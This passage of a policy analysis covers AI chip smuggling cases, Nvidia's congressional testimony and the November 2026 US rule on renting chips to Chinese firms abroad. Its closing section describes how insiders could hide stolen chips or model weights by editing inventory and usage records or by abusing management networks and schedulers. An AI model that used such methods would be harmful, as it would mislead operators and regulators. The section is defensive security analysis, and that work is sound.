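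Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after the cutoff (described in Stanciuc (2026), *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). At the same rough prices, that is 16,000 to 26,000 chips. Nvidia's decision did not by itself bind the server makers and distributors who already held its hardware. The government could have bound them by putting Megaspeed on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties that exporters need a license to supply. BIS listed Megaspeed and six affiliates only in November 2026 (Stanciuc (2026), *US blacklists Megaspeed*), about 17 months after Nvidia acted.

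Some or all of the $787 million worth of imported chips may be running in Megaspeed's own data centers, so the imports alone do not show that chips were diverted. The company has announced an inventory audit to account for its restricted GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

The allegation that Megaspeed's chips went to China became official on December 8, 2026, when prosecutors unsealed a new version of the March indictment. It adds a fourth man, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese electronics executive. The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that he used his own companies as a front for orders from Megaspeed and customers in China, including some with ties to the Chinese military. The department also says that another of his companies develops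 components for Chinese missiles and radar, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

According to Farrell, Liaw allegedly told a broker to have a Japanese front company buy more than 1,000 servers, some with Blackwell chips, and ship them to Megaspeed. If these were standard eight-chip servers, the order came to more than 8,000 chips. Japan is a close US ally, so a seller who screened the order by country would probably have approved it. Prosecutors did not name Company-1 in March, and it should not be assumed to be Megaspeed.

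The new charges also concern who actually runs a buyer. Prosecutors allege that a person they call "Owner-1" kept a leadership role at Megaspeed after stepping down as managing director in November 2023. Farrell notes that this person's career matches that of Alice Huang, an executive who has not been charged. According to Stanciuc, Nvidia's lawyer had told a White House official that she was "not as important" in Megaspeed as she claimed. If prosecutors are right, a customer check based on the company's registered officers would have missed one of the people in charge.

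### Charges, admissions and convictions

The best-established case is smaller. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, using false paperwork to hide what the goods were and where they were going. Prosecutors charged two other men over a related scheme, alleging that straw buyers obtained chips and that workers at American warehouses replaced the Nvidia labels with those of an invented brand before the chips left the United States.

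A month earlier, prosecutors in Florida had charged four people with sending 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to China and trying to send newer models, with Malaysia and Thailand as transit points.

| Party | What prosecutors or officials say | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Hao Hsu and Hao Global | Exported or tried to export at least $160 million of chips | Pleaded guilty in October 2025 |
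| Four defendants in Florida | Sent 400 A100s to China and attempted further shipments | Charged in November 2025 |
| Willy Sun | Brokered diverted servers and prepared dummies | Charged in March 2026, signed a plea agreement in September |
| Wally Liaw | Directed false orders | Pleaded not guilty, awaiting trial |
| Steven Chang | Directed false orders | Charged, fugitive |
| Sam Shao | Financed purchases and arranged shipment to China | Charged in December 2026, fugitive |
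| Megaspeed | Received servers and had some diverted for itself and its customers | Under criminal investigation and on the Entity List |
| Alice Huang | Under investigation | Not charged |
| Nvidia and Jensen Huang | Not accused of direct involvement | Not charged |

Shao, like the three men charged in March, faces up to 20 years in prison for conspiring to violate export controls and up to five years on each of two other conspiracy counts. The Justice Department has said it has no evidence that Jensen Huang broke the law (Scribner, 2026, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*).

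Other governments are pursuing cases too. Tom's Hardware reported that Malaysia and Singapore had stepped up their investigations and that a Chinese national faced charges over 917 smuggled servers. At eight chips each, those servers would hold about 7,300 chips.

### What Huang told Congress

CBS News' *House lawmakers release Jensen Huang transcript from interview with Nvidia CEO* (2026) recounts that Nvidia ousted Huang as chief executive in the fall of 2026 and then reinstated him. The leaders of two House committees questioned him under oath on December 1, and the committees released the transcript on December 4. He testified to the Senate Banking Committee between those dates.

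In 2025 Huang claimed there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), he acknowledged in the House interview having seen reports of smuggling and did not deny them, but would not say whether he stood by his earlier remark. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said Huang had acknowledged that some Nvidia chips reached China. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) highlights an excerpt in which Huang also agreed that the United States needs to combat smuggling and have strong licensing rules.

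Huang conceded that smuggling happens but did not admit a violation by Nvidia. In written testimony, he maintained that, as far as he knew, Megaspeed had sent none of its chips on to China, according to EconoTimes' *Meeks Says NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang Acknowledged Chip Diversion to China* (2026). A week later, prosecutors alleged that Megaspeed had sent some there.

Huang's testimony gives little information about what Nvidia knew. PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026) reported that the committees counted 138 uses of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know". According to the committee's summary, which his critics wrote, he did not know or recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or why it stopped. Two days later he told the senators about the unopened boxes.

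Huang also testified that he learned of the block on Megaspeed "quite a bit later". Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, contradicted this, saying under oath that he told Huang "right away" and that Huang accepted it, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away' about Megaspeed* (2026). Gioino (2026) reported in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia. Those letters could matter legally because an exporter's liability often depends on what it knew and when.

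As his main defense, Huang told the senators that diversion probably came from Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer" (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). That fairly describes some routes, but in the March case the server maker was Nvidia's own customer, and prosecutors say that its co-founder helped to arrange the false orders.

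Distance also doesn't explain all the gaps in Nvidia's checks. Teter said he knew of no Nvidia checks inside China on where its H200 chips had ended up, according to *What Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* (Evans, 2026). Nvidia was openly trying to sell those chips to known Chinese buyers.

### How many chips have reached China

No one has an exact count of smuggled AI chips. The best-known estimate is in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), which Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist wrote for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because customs declarations don't accurately record smuggled chips, so Grunewald and Fist had to rely on press reports and other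 public evidence of the trade.

The prosecutions can be used to roughly check the estimate. If the March allegations are true, one group moved roughly 10,000 to 17,000 chips in about three weeks of 2025. That was a year after the period the estimate covers, and the group may have been unusually busy in those weeks. Even so, the estimate's lower end of 10,000 chips for all smugglers in a whole year now looks too low. The cases can't test the upper end, because they include only people who got caught. Adding the cases together would not help, since the servers that allegedly went to Megaspeed in spring 2025 may be among those in the March allegations.

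The median of 140,000 is four times the 35,000 chips that the United States let G42 buy in November 2025. The comparison overstates how much computing power the smugglers moved, because most of their chips in 2024 would have been older and weaker than a GB300.

### What the evidence says about the Gulf

No public prosecution appears to involve advanced AI chips shipped from or through a Gulf state. The closest public claim comes from a single unnamed source, who told Reuters in January 2025 that investigators had tracked organized smuggling to China from Malaysia, Singapore and the UAE. There have since been investigations and criminal cases involving Malaysia and Singapore, but the claim about the UAE remains an allegation with no named company, shipment or defendant.

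This is only somewhat reassuring, because the Gulf had few advanced chips to lose until late 2025. BIS had been licensing them slowly, while Southeast Asian companies could often buy them without a license. The November 2026 rule adds little reassurance. It lists Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as having a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, and no Gulf state. The list was meant to impose a license requirement, and all six Gulf states already had one (except for the UAE's approved entities), so BIS had no need to list them, whatever it thought of the risk.

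The UAE's record with other controlled goods is considerably worse. In 2006 BIS restricted exports to Mayrow General Trading, a Dubai company, and related firms over electronic components that could be used in roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan. In 2008 the Justice Department announced charges against eight people and eight companies, including Mayrow, for allegedly buying American components and sending them to Iran through Dubai and other transit points. BIS had by then proposed a new country group for "destinations of diversion concern". Many observers thought the UAE was its main target, and the UAE passed an export control law in August 2007.

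The trade continued despite the law. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Western companies largely stopped selling electronics to Russia, and intermediaries in third countries took over. The UAE's exports of electronic parts to Russia rose more than sevenfold in 2022, to almost $283 million, according to Russian customs data that the Free Russia Foundation analyzed and the *Financial Times* reported in 2023. The United States has since sanctioned several UAE-based traders for supplying Russia. Not all of those exports were illegal under UAE law, but they show how quickly UAE trading companies can step in when other suppliers withdraw.

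AI servers are attractive to the same kind of trader. An air-cooled server with eight chips weighs about 130 kilograms and, at $30,000 to $50,000 per chip, sells for $240,000 to $400,000. That is roughly $1,800 to $3,100 per kilogram, so even expensive detours by air add little to the price.

However, the companies that moved parts to Russia and Iran were mostly small traders with little to lose, unlike G42 and Humain. Their record is therefore relevant mainly to the forwarders, warehouses and distributors between the server maker and the data center, including the unvetted distributors that may supply Core42. The first Gulf diversion case, if there is one, would probably start with one of these intermediaries.

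### Whether the racks are too big to steal

In June 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, dismissed the idea that people could smuggle these chips in a briefcase. He argued that the chips come in two-ton racks eight feet tall, and that an inspector can visit the data center and count them. Huang had made a similar point about the size of Nvidia's newest systems a few weeks earlier.

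This argument is strong for a rack that is already running. A GB300 rack holds 72 chips and needs liquid cooling and well over 100 kilowatts of power. Removing one means draining and disconnecting it, then rolling it past guards and cameras, and the cluster's software would detect the loss within seconds. Anyone taking the 42 racks in the earlier example from a working hall in Abu Dhabi would very probably need the operator's consent. The recipient would also need a hall built to cool them, which rules out most small buyers.

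None of this protects a rack in transit. Freight companies move two-ton loads every day, and a forwarder given new instructions can easily send a rack to the wrong country. The servers in the March indictment were heavy, expensive and numerous, yet $510 million worth of them allegedly reached China within weeks. The defendants also allegedly prepared for inventory counts by building dummy servers.

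Technicians can also remove part of a rack. The 72 chips sit in 18 trays of four that slide out for repair, so 3,000 chips amount to 750 trays. A tray is of limited use without the rest of the rack, so it is a poor target for a casual thief, but a buyer who already owned such racks and needed spare parts might want it.

Older chips are much easier to move and to use. H100s and H200s usually come in air-cooled servers that run in an ordinary data center, and some models are single cards that a person can carry. Microsoft disclosed in November 2025 that it had already accumulated a mix of A100, H100 and H200 chips in the UAE equivalent to 21,500 A100s. As newer systems arrive, owners will start to sell or retire these older chips, which will then leave the data center with the owner's permission. They will still be valuable in China.

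## How a restricted customer can use chips without moving them

A company that rents a chip gets nearly everything it would get from a smuggled one, without having to disguise a shipment or build and cool a data center. The chip stays in its rack in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh, and the customer's engineers use it over the internet from anywhere. Until November 2026, American export law mostly allowed this, even for Chinese companies that could not legally buy the same chip. A rule in force since November 19 requires a license for larger rentals, but it depends heavily on what data center operators know about their customers.

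### What a cloud operator can see

A small customer opens an account online and pays by the hour, while a large one signs a contract for a fixed number of chips over months or years. In both cases, the operator keeps the chips and gives the customer login credentials. The customer then uploads its data and code, runs the job it chooses and downloads the results, which may include the weights of a finished model.

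The company that signs the contract may not employ the engineers who log in. A subsidiary can sign for its parent, and a reseller can rent a block of chips and sublet it in smaller pieces. Both arrangements are common and usually innocent, but they mean the operator may not deal directly with the real user.

| Question | What the operator usually has | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the customer? | Registration papers, a billing address, a named contact | The owner behind a shell company, or a reseller's own clients |
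| Who pays? | Bank or card details | Where the payer got the money |
| Who logs in? | Account names, times, network addresses | Whom that person works for |
| How much do they use? | Chip-hours for each account | The same owner's other accounts, and its use of other clouds |
| What is the job? | Power draw, traffic between chips, volume of data in and out | The code, the data and the purpose |

Chip-hours are the operator's best evidence because the operator uses them to bill customers. A customer that keeps 500 chips busy for 30 days (720 hours) uses 500 × 720 = 360,000 chip-hours, whatever name is on the account.

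An operator can also often tell training from other work. A training run keeps hundreds or thousands of chips at nearly full load for weeks, with constant traffic between them, whereas chips that answer users' questions are busier at some hours than at others. But the operator cannot tell from the load or the traffic what the model is for. Newer Nvidia chips also offer confidential computing, which banks and hospitals have good reasons to want because it shields a customer's data and code from the operator's staff while the job runs. A customer that leases whole servers may install all of its own software, leaving the operator with little more than electricity and network readings.

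### The law before November 2026

According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS did not count cloud computing as an export. US controls therefore did not stop a data center from giving remote access to its chips to customers in countries where shipping the chips would have needed a license.

Selling the chips was different, because since November 2023 exporters have needed a license to send them to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, even if the company is located elsewhere. This matters in a trading city like Dubai because D:5 includes Russia and Iran as well as China.

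For about a year, some sellers may have believed that this requirement had lapsed. The Diffusion Rule had moved the part that covers top-tier chips into a new section of the regulations, and BIS then announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. This left it unclear whether a Chinese company's subsidiary in a country like Malaysia still needed a license to buy Blackwell chips. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) cites a single unnamed Reuters source in the chip supply chain, who thought that hundreds of thousands of chips had moved through this gap. If that is right, Chinese companies may have obtained as many chips in a year this way as through smuggling.

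The confusion got worse in May 2026. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that BIS's announcement was a "rule" and could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress. In *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) thought the finding would have little practical effect because the office can't make BIS enforce anything.

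On May 31, BIS issued guidance confirming that the 2023 requirement still applied. In June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) added that the guidance covered servers and other products containing the chips. Nvidia told Reuters that the guidance changed nothing for the company because the Commerce Department had already sent it a letter to the same effect.

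The guidance left two ways for a Chinese company to keep using American chips abroad. "Bona fide operators" of data centers could go on running chips they already had "until further notice", and BIS didn't define the phrase. The larger gap was that a Malaysian company could buy 5,000 Blackwell chips for a hall in Kuala Lumpur and rent them all to a Chinese company that would have needed a license to buy them itself.

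Operators that rented to Chinese customers did run some risk. In May 2025 BIS warned that it might put a foreign company on the Entity List for training models on behalf of Chinese parties if those models could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, it could do so even if the company had broken no export rule. But an operator that can't see what a job is for would have had trouble knowing when it risked being listed.

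### What the November rule requires

The new rule adds section 744.24 to the export regulations. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides a "significant" amount of computing to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. Data centers inside the United States appear to fall outside the rule, because renting out a chip there does not involve exporting it.

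As elsewhere in export law, awareness of a high probability that something is true counts as knowledge of it. Officials can also infer knowledge from willful avoidance of the facts, so an operator can't protect itself by deliberately not asking about its customers. BIS requires data centers and chip exporters to do "robust due diligence" on customers, including checking whether people in D:5 countries or Macau directly or indirectly own or control them.

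The duty to get a license continues after delivery. If a data center starts selling significant computing to Chinese companies a year after its chips arrive, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer must get a license then. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to a holder that took no part in the original sale. A company also cannot avoid the rule by building American chips into a foreign-made server, because the exemption that export law often gives foreign products with a small share of American content does not apply.

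BIS treats renting much more gently than selling.

| | Shipping chips to a Chinese company's overseas arm | Renting chips to it overseas |
|---|---|---|
| Amount that needs a license | Any | More than 12,000,000 TPP |
| Must the supplier know who the customer is? | No, at least for top-tier chips under the May 2026 guidance | Yes |
| How BIS reviews applications | Presumption of denial | Case by case |
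| Exempt use | None for recommender systems | Commercial recommender systems |

The entry on knowledge for shipped chips follows Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026). According to the firm, moving the license requirement to its new section made exporters strictly liable, so BIS could pursue an exporter that did not know its customer was Chinese-owned. The presumption of denial comes from the January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, which made BIS more open to some chip sales inside China but kept the stricter policy for Chinese companies elsewhere.

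Commercial recommender systems choose which products or videos to show each user of a shop or social network. BIS exempts them because it thinks they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption is valuable to Chinese retail and video companies with many customers abroad. It is hard to police because the same chips can train a recommender one week and a language model the next, and the operator often can't see which one a customer is training.

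Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, to get a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This threat is unusually indirect for a licensing rule, probably because a service that began before the rule involves no new export or change of use, so BIS has no transaction to license. BIS can still cut off the operator's next delivery.

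The rule's other main part is the license requirement for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American companies there are exempt if they file reports, which *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as monthly. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, but adding Saudi Arabia would change little, since chips bound for it already need a license.

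### How many chips the limit allows

TPP measures speed, so the limit appears to restrict how many chips Chinese customers can use at once, not how long they can use them. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP per chip. The limit of 12,000,000 TPP is therefore equivalent to just under 758 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,832).

It takes far fewer of the newer chips to reach the limit. Nvidia lists a rack of 72 GB300s at 1,080,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, or 15,000 trillion per chip. Each chip scores 15,000 × 4 = 60,000, so 200 of them reach exactly 12,000,000. The table shows the same calculation for AMD's MI355X, which Humain already runs, and for Vera Rubin, which it plans to buy. All the figures exclude the extra speed that chipmakers advertise for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros.

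| Hardware | Operations per second, in trillions | TPP | Number that exceeds the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 (8-bit) | 15,832 | 758 chips |
| AMD MI355X | 10,100 (6-bit) | 60,600 | 199 chips |
| Nvidia GB300 | 15,000 (4-bit) | 60,000 | 201 chips |
| Rack of 72 GB300s | 1,080,000 (4-bit) | 4,320,000 | 3 racks |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin | 35,000–50,000 (4-bit) | 140,000–200,000 | 61–86 chips |
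| Rack of 72 Vera Rubin chips | 2,520,000–3,600,000 (4-bit) | 10,100,000–14,400,000 | 1–2 racks |

The figure for Vera Rubin is a range because Nvidia publishes a lower speed for training than for running models. If the higher speed counts, a single rack exceeds the limit. The limit is a fixed number, so unless BIS raises it, a Chinese company will be able to rent fewer chips of each new generation without a license.

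These amounts are tiny at a Gulf site. The first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi has room for roughly 60,000 to 86,000 Blackwell chips, so 200 GB300s would take up about a quarter to a third of 1 percent of that capacity and draw about half a megawatt. Humain has set aside 20 MW of its planned expansion for its own cloud service, and even there the limit would be about 2 percent of the power.

A customer under the limit could still train a model that was strong in 2024, given several months, and do a good deal of smaller research. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours on H800 chips, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. A customer with 757 H100s, just under the limit, could do that much work in about five months. With 200 GB300s, the same work would take closer to eight months, because the GB300's lead over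 the H100 is smaller in the 8-bit arithmetic that DeepSeek mostly used than in the 4-bit arithmetic that determines its TPP. The 16,384 H100s that Meta used to train Llama 3 would be about 22 times the limit.

BIS does not make clear whether the limit applies to each customer or to all of them together. In one passage it refers to computing for "an entity" headquartered in a listed country, and in others to "companies". If the limit applies to each customer, the first phase in Abu Dhabi could in theory serve 300 or more Chinese companies, each using 200 GB300s, without a license. If it applies to all of them together, the whole site could offer them only 200 in total. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing they sell to Chinese and other D:5 customers from the rest, which would make most sense if the limit covers those customers together. Given the ambiguity,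 a cautious operator should count their combined use toward the limit.

The total also applies across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If the UAE spreads its planned campus over several sites, they will probably count as one data center. A large American cloud company's data centers around the world also share networks and copy data to one another, so BIS could conceivably treat dozens of them as linked. The company would then have a single allowance of 200 GB300s for all its Chinese customers abroad.

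### What follows for the Gulf

Approved status in the UAE doesn't exempt anyone from the new control, section 744.24 of the export regulations. The July rule in the Federal Register left the license requirements of part 744, which includes this section, in force for approved entities. BIS applies the section to data centers "wherever located". G42, Core42 and the American cloud companies can still receive unlimited chips without a license for their own use or for most customers, but they need a license if they know that Chinese companies will get more than 12,000,000 TPP of the computing.

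Microsoft in Abu Dhabi has the same duty as Core42, because the exemption for US companies applies only to shipments to the five newly listed countries. For the same reason, G42 would gain nothing under section 744.24 by becoming an American company.

Suppose Core42 has a hall full of GB300s and a Chinese company wants to rent some of them, starting after the rule took effect. Assume Core42 has no other customers from D:5 countries or Macau.

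| Rental | License under section 744.24? |
|---|---|
| 100 chips (6,000,000 TPP) | No |
| 300 chips (18,000,000 TPP) | Yes |
| 300 chips to run a shopping site's recommendations | No |
| 300 chips through the company's Dubai subsidiary | Yes, because the ultimate parent is in China |
| 300 chips through an independent Dubai reseller, with Core42's knowledge | Yes |
| 300 chips through a reseller that has fooled Core42 after a proper check | Probably not, until Core42 learns the truth |

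A case marked "no" in the table could still need a license, because the older controls on weapons and military intelligence have no lower limit. Even 100 chips could require one if Core42 knew they were being used for either purpose.

Before shipping to Core42, a server maker must consider whom Core42 will serve, and Core42 must check again as its customers change. These duties partly fix the July rule, which let approved companies receive chips without any published duty to vet the people who rent them. But BIS's summary of the November rule mentions no requirement that Gulf operators report their customers. Without one, BIS would learn of a rental from a license application, a tip or an investigation.

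Humain is in a similar position, but its chips come under licenses that may carry stricter conditions on customers. A Saudi company that runs a DeepSeek model on Humain's chips for its own purposes needs no license under section 744.24, because it doesn't matter where the model was developed. A joint project that used Humain's chips to do a large training job for DeepSeek would need one, because the rule covers computing provided "to or for" a Chinese company, whichever partner signs the contract.

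### Objections and BIS's reasons

BIS calls the new control "a logical extension" of the existing ones. If a Chinese company needs a license to receive a chip in Riyadh, it makes little sense to let it use the same chip there without one. According to BIS (2026), the aim is to prevent the use of remote computing in third countries to get around the limits on shipments. The rule lists weapons development, cyber-espionage and the theft of algorithms among the dangers. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman welcomed the rule and said that China had been exploiting such gaps for years.

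The consistency argument is strong for a company that rents thousands of chips on a long contract. It is weaker for short rentals, because the operator can end them and the customer never owns hardware that it could keep using for years. BIS seems to have partly accepted this distinction by setting a limit and reviewing applications case by case.

Cloud companies had started objecting before the rule appeared. In early November, Nvidia reportedly told data center customers to limit Chinese companies to 49 percent of their business. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers*, citing the *Financial Times*, says sales staff gave the instruction orally. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes one reaction: "It will definitely hurt business."

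A large operator can stay within Nvidia's cap and still exceed the government's limit, which is far lower. An operator with 10,000 GB300s that gave Chinese customers access to 49 percent of them would be providing 4,900 chips, more than 24 times what section 744.24 allows without a license. The day after BIS released the rule, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reported that Nvidia was warning its customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits.

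Lawyers instead criticize BIS's claims in the rule about whether past rentals were legal. Operators signed those contracts while BIS held in its own opinions that cloud computing fell outside its rules, so they can reasonably object if officials now treat the rentals as violations.

The rule's drafting has also drawn criticism. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written it, and Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS's licensing staff will have to interpret terms they didn't draft, such as "linked data centers". BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027 and could still change the limit or how operators add up their sites.

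### Where the rule is weakest

A customer can stay under the limit by renting from several unrelated operators. Each operator may truthfully report that a Chinese company is using only 150 of its chips, and none can see the others' records. BIS could add up the amounts only if every operator reported them, and it has announced no such requirement.

Splitting chips across many rentals makes it harder to train a large model, though, because chips exchange results much more slowly between data centers than inside one. Reaching 10,000 GB300s in lots of 200 would take 50 separate rentals, which together would be a poor substitute for a single cluster. Splitting works better for running finished models or training many small ones, since those jobs need little communication between sites.

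Front companies are a more serious problem because they can rent a large cluster in one place. The license requirement depends on where a customer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters, and a Dubai company owned directly by a few people in China may have no parent company. BIS tells operators to investigate ownership and control by people in D:5 countries, but in the rule's summary this is part of due diligence, and the license requirement still depends on headquarters. An operator could find Chinese owners, conclude that the company is really run from Dubai, and rent to it without a license, though the operator would be taking a risk if the owners were acting for a company in China.

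Checking ownership is hard even for a supplier with a lot at stake. Nvidia sold chips to Megaspeed for years, and prosecutors now dispute who was running that company. A cloud operator with thousands of smaller customers can't investigate each of them as closely. It could concentrate on the largest, since a customer needs about three racks of GB300s to exceed the limit alone. Most sites should have a manageable number of customers that large.

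Resellers make that shortcut less reliable. To Core42, a reseller with 2,000 chips is one customer with a Dubai address, whether it serves one Chinese client or 500 local ones. Core42 could require resellers by contract to name their large clients, then compare those names with the network traffic. If it chose not to, officials might call that willful avoidance, but they would first have to learn about the client and then prove what Core42 had known or avoided knowing.

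The knowledge test therefore works best on operators that want to comply and have a lot to lose, which probably describes G42 and the American cloud companies. It gives them a strong reason to question any customer that wants several racks. If a customer deceives an honest operator, the operator commits no violation under section 744.24, and the customer can keep the model it trained.

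## Security weaknesses inside a cluster and who could exploit them

The chip count and customer list both come largely from the operator's own records, so an intruder or dishonest employee who can edit those records can hide a theft. How much they can steal depends on which part of the cluster they reach.

### The layers of a cluster

| Layer | What a weakness could allow | Result |
|---|---|---|
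| Building and staff | Someone carries hardware out or attaches a device to a machine | Chips removed or weights copied |
| Suppliers and maintenance contractors | Working chips leave among faulty ones, or a part arrives already altered | Chips removed or weights copied |
| Management network | Someone controls many servers at once or edits the inventory | Any of the three |
| Software that assigns jobs | Someone runs work that no approved customer ordered | Compute used without authorization |
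| Storage for model weights | Someone copies a model | Weights copied |

Guards and cameras can keep strangers out, but technicians at a large site open racks every day, and electricians and cooling engineers work beside them. Even a short visit can create a security risk. RAND (2024), an American research organization, notes in *Securing AI Model Weights* that a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Stealing chips takes longer and probably requires help from an insider.

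Suppliers and contractors have legitimate reasons to enter a cluster. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a nonprofit task force, would have operators inspect parts for tampering, test a sample of AI chips before accepting delivery, and hold subcontractors to the same terms. It would also have a vetted employee escort every visiting vendor through the most sensitive areas.

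Most servers contain a small extra computer used to manage the server. Staff reach it over a separate management network and can use it to restart the server, replace its built-in software or list its parts, even when the main system is down. Running thousands of servers without such a network would be very difficult, but an intruder on it may be able to control all of them, at a level below any security software the customers have installed. The operator's inventory often uses data from the same network, so the intruder may also be able to change the record of what the operator owns.

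A program called a scheduler queues jobs, assigns them to free chips, starts them and records the chip-hours. Some chips usually sit idle between jobs, and an administrator could lend them to an outsider without making any paying customer wait. Even enough chips to train a large model might not stand out. Two hundred GB300s, or 0.6 percent of a 35,000-chip site, could repeat DeepSeek V3's final training run in about eight months.

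Model weights are hard to confine to one place. A chip can run a model only if the weights are in memory, so a busy service keeps copies on every group of servers that answers users, as well as in its main store and backups. RAND recommends limiting the copies to a few closely monitored systems. The experts it interviewed disagreed about how many people should have access, and some thought weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens.

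Another disputed defence is a cap on the speed at which data can leave the machines that hold the weights. At 1 megabit a second, copying out a one-terabyte model would take about three months (8 trillion bits ÷ 1 million = 8 million seconds, or 93 days). But a site in Abu Dhabi that served 100,000 people at once, sending each of them 20 words a second at about 6 bytes a word, would need to send 12 megabytes a second. A cap that high would let a thief copy the whole model in under a day. A cap therefore protects a research cluster much better than a public service, unless the operator splits the service into many small units and caps each one.

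### How a false record hides a loss

If a technician removes one tray of four chips from a GB300 rack, the management software registers the loss within seconds and the inventory falls by four. But if a colleague with administrator rights changes the entry back, the inventory will match the delivery papers, and an auditor who compares only those two records will pass the site. False usage records can hide stolen computing in the same way. If an administrator deletes the record of a job, or charges the job to the company's own testing account, the customer list will show nothing suspicious.

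This kind of fraud is harder when different people keep the records. The chipmaker's repair file, the electricity readings and the network provider's traffic data may all contain traces of the same chips, and one dishonest administrator is unlikely to control all three records. RAND's stricter recommendations apply a similar principle inside the site. They call for more than one person to approve sensitive actions, and for hardware to protect the monitoring logs so that an intruder who takes over the software can't rewrite them.

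Thiergart and colleagues also propose that each AI chip sign a statement of its identity and configuration, using a key that the chip's hardware protects. An inspector could then trust the statement without trusting the server that passed it on. Both proposals are meant to protect model weights, but they would also make a false inventory harder to maintain.

### Who would try

Smugglers want hardware they can sell, and a GB300 rack holds $2.1 million worth of chips at about $29,000 each. RAND describes a criminal syndicate's operation as involving roughly ten professionals, several months of work and a budget of up to $1 million. Selling the chips from one rack could cover that budget twice and leave plenty of money for bribes, but diverting a rack before it arrives is probably much easier than stealing one from the cluster.

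A foreign intelligence service has better reasons to go after weights, because it can copy them in secret. RAND estimates that a standard operation by a leading cyber power takes about 100 people, a year of work and up to $10 million, and that the top countries can each run more than 100 of these a year. It also cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, so stealing such a model could cost about an eighth as much as training it.

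An employee might help an attacker, for money or under threat. RAND's experts disagreed about much else but generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. Most of the UAE's workforce comes from abroad, so foreign intelligence services may be able to threaten workers' relatives in places where neither the employer nor the Emirati police can protect them. The Cipher Brief argues that Beijing could use relatives in China to pressure even a G42 executive who did not want to cooperate.

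The host state can order an operator to open a data hall or hand over data, so it doesn't need to break in. It may also be able to forbid the staff to tell anyone. In its analysis, RAND mostly assumes that a foreign government steals in secret, but it warns that companies will find model weights significantly harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for cyber or physical operations at home.

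The UAE may be such a country. *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites *Wired*'s description of years of covert hacking and surveillance by the Emirati government and a state-controlled company called DarkMatter. G42 reportedly absorbed large parts of DarkMatter after a scandal in 2019.

Abu Dhabi would probably gain little by passing chips to China, since it could lose its supply of new ones. It might have more use for a tenant's data or the weights of a leading model. The UAE wants its own AI as well as access to American models, and a presidential adviser told a 2024 conference that the country was building platforms that "we control".

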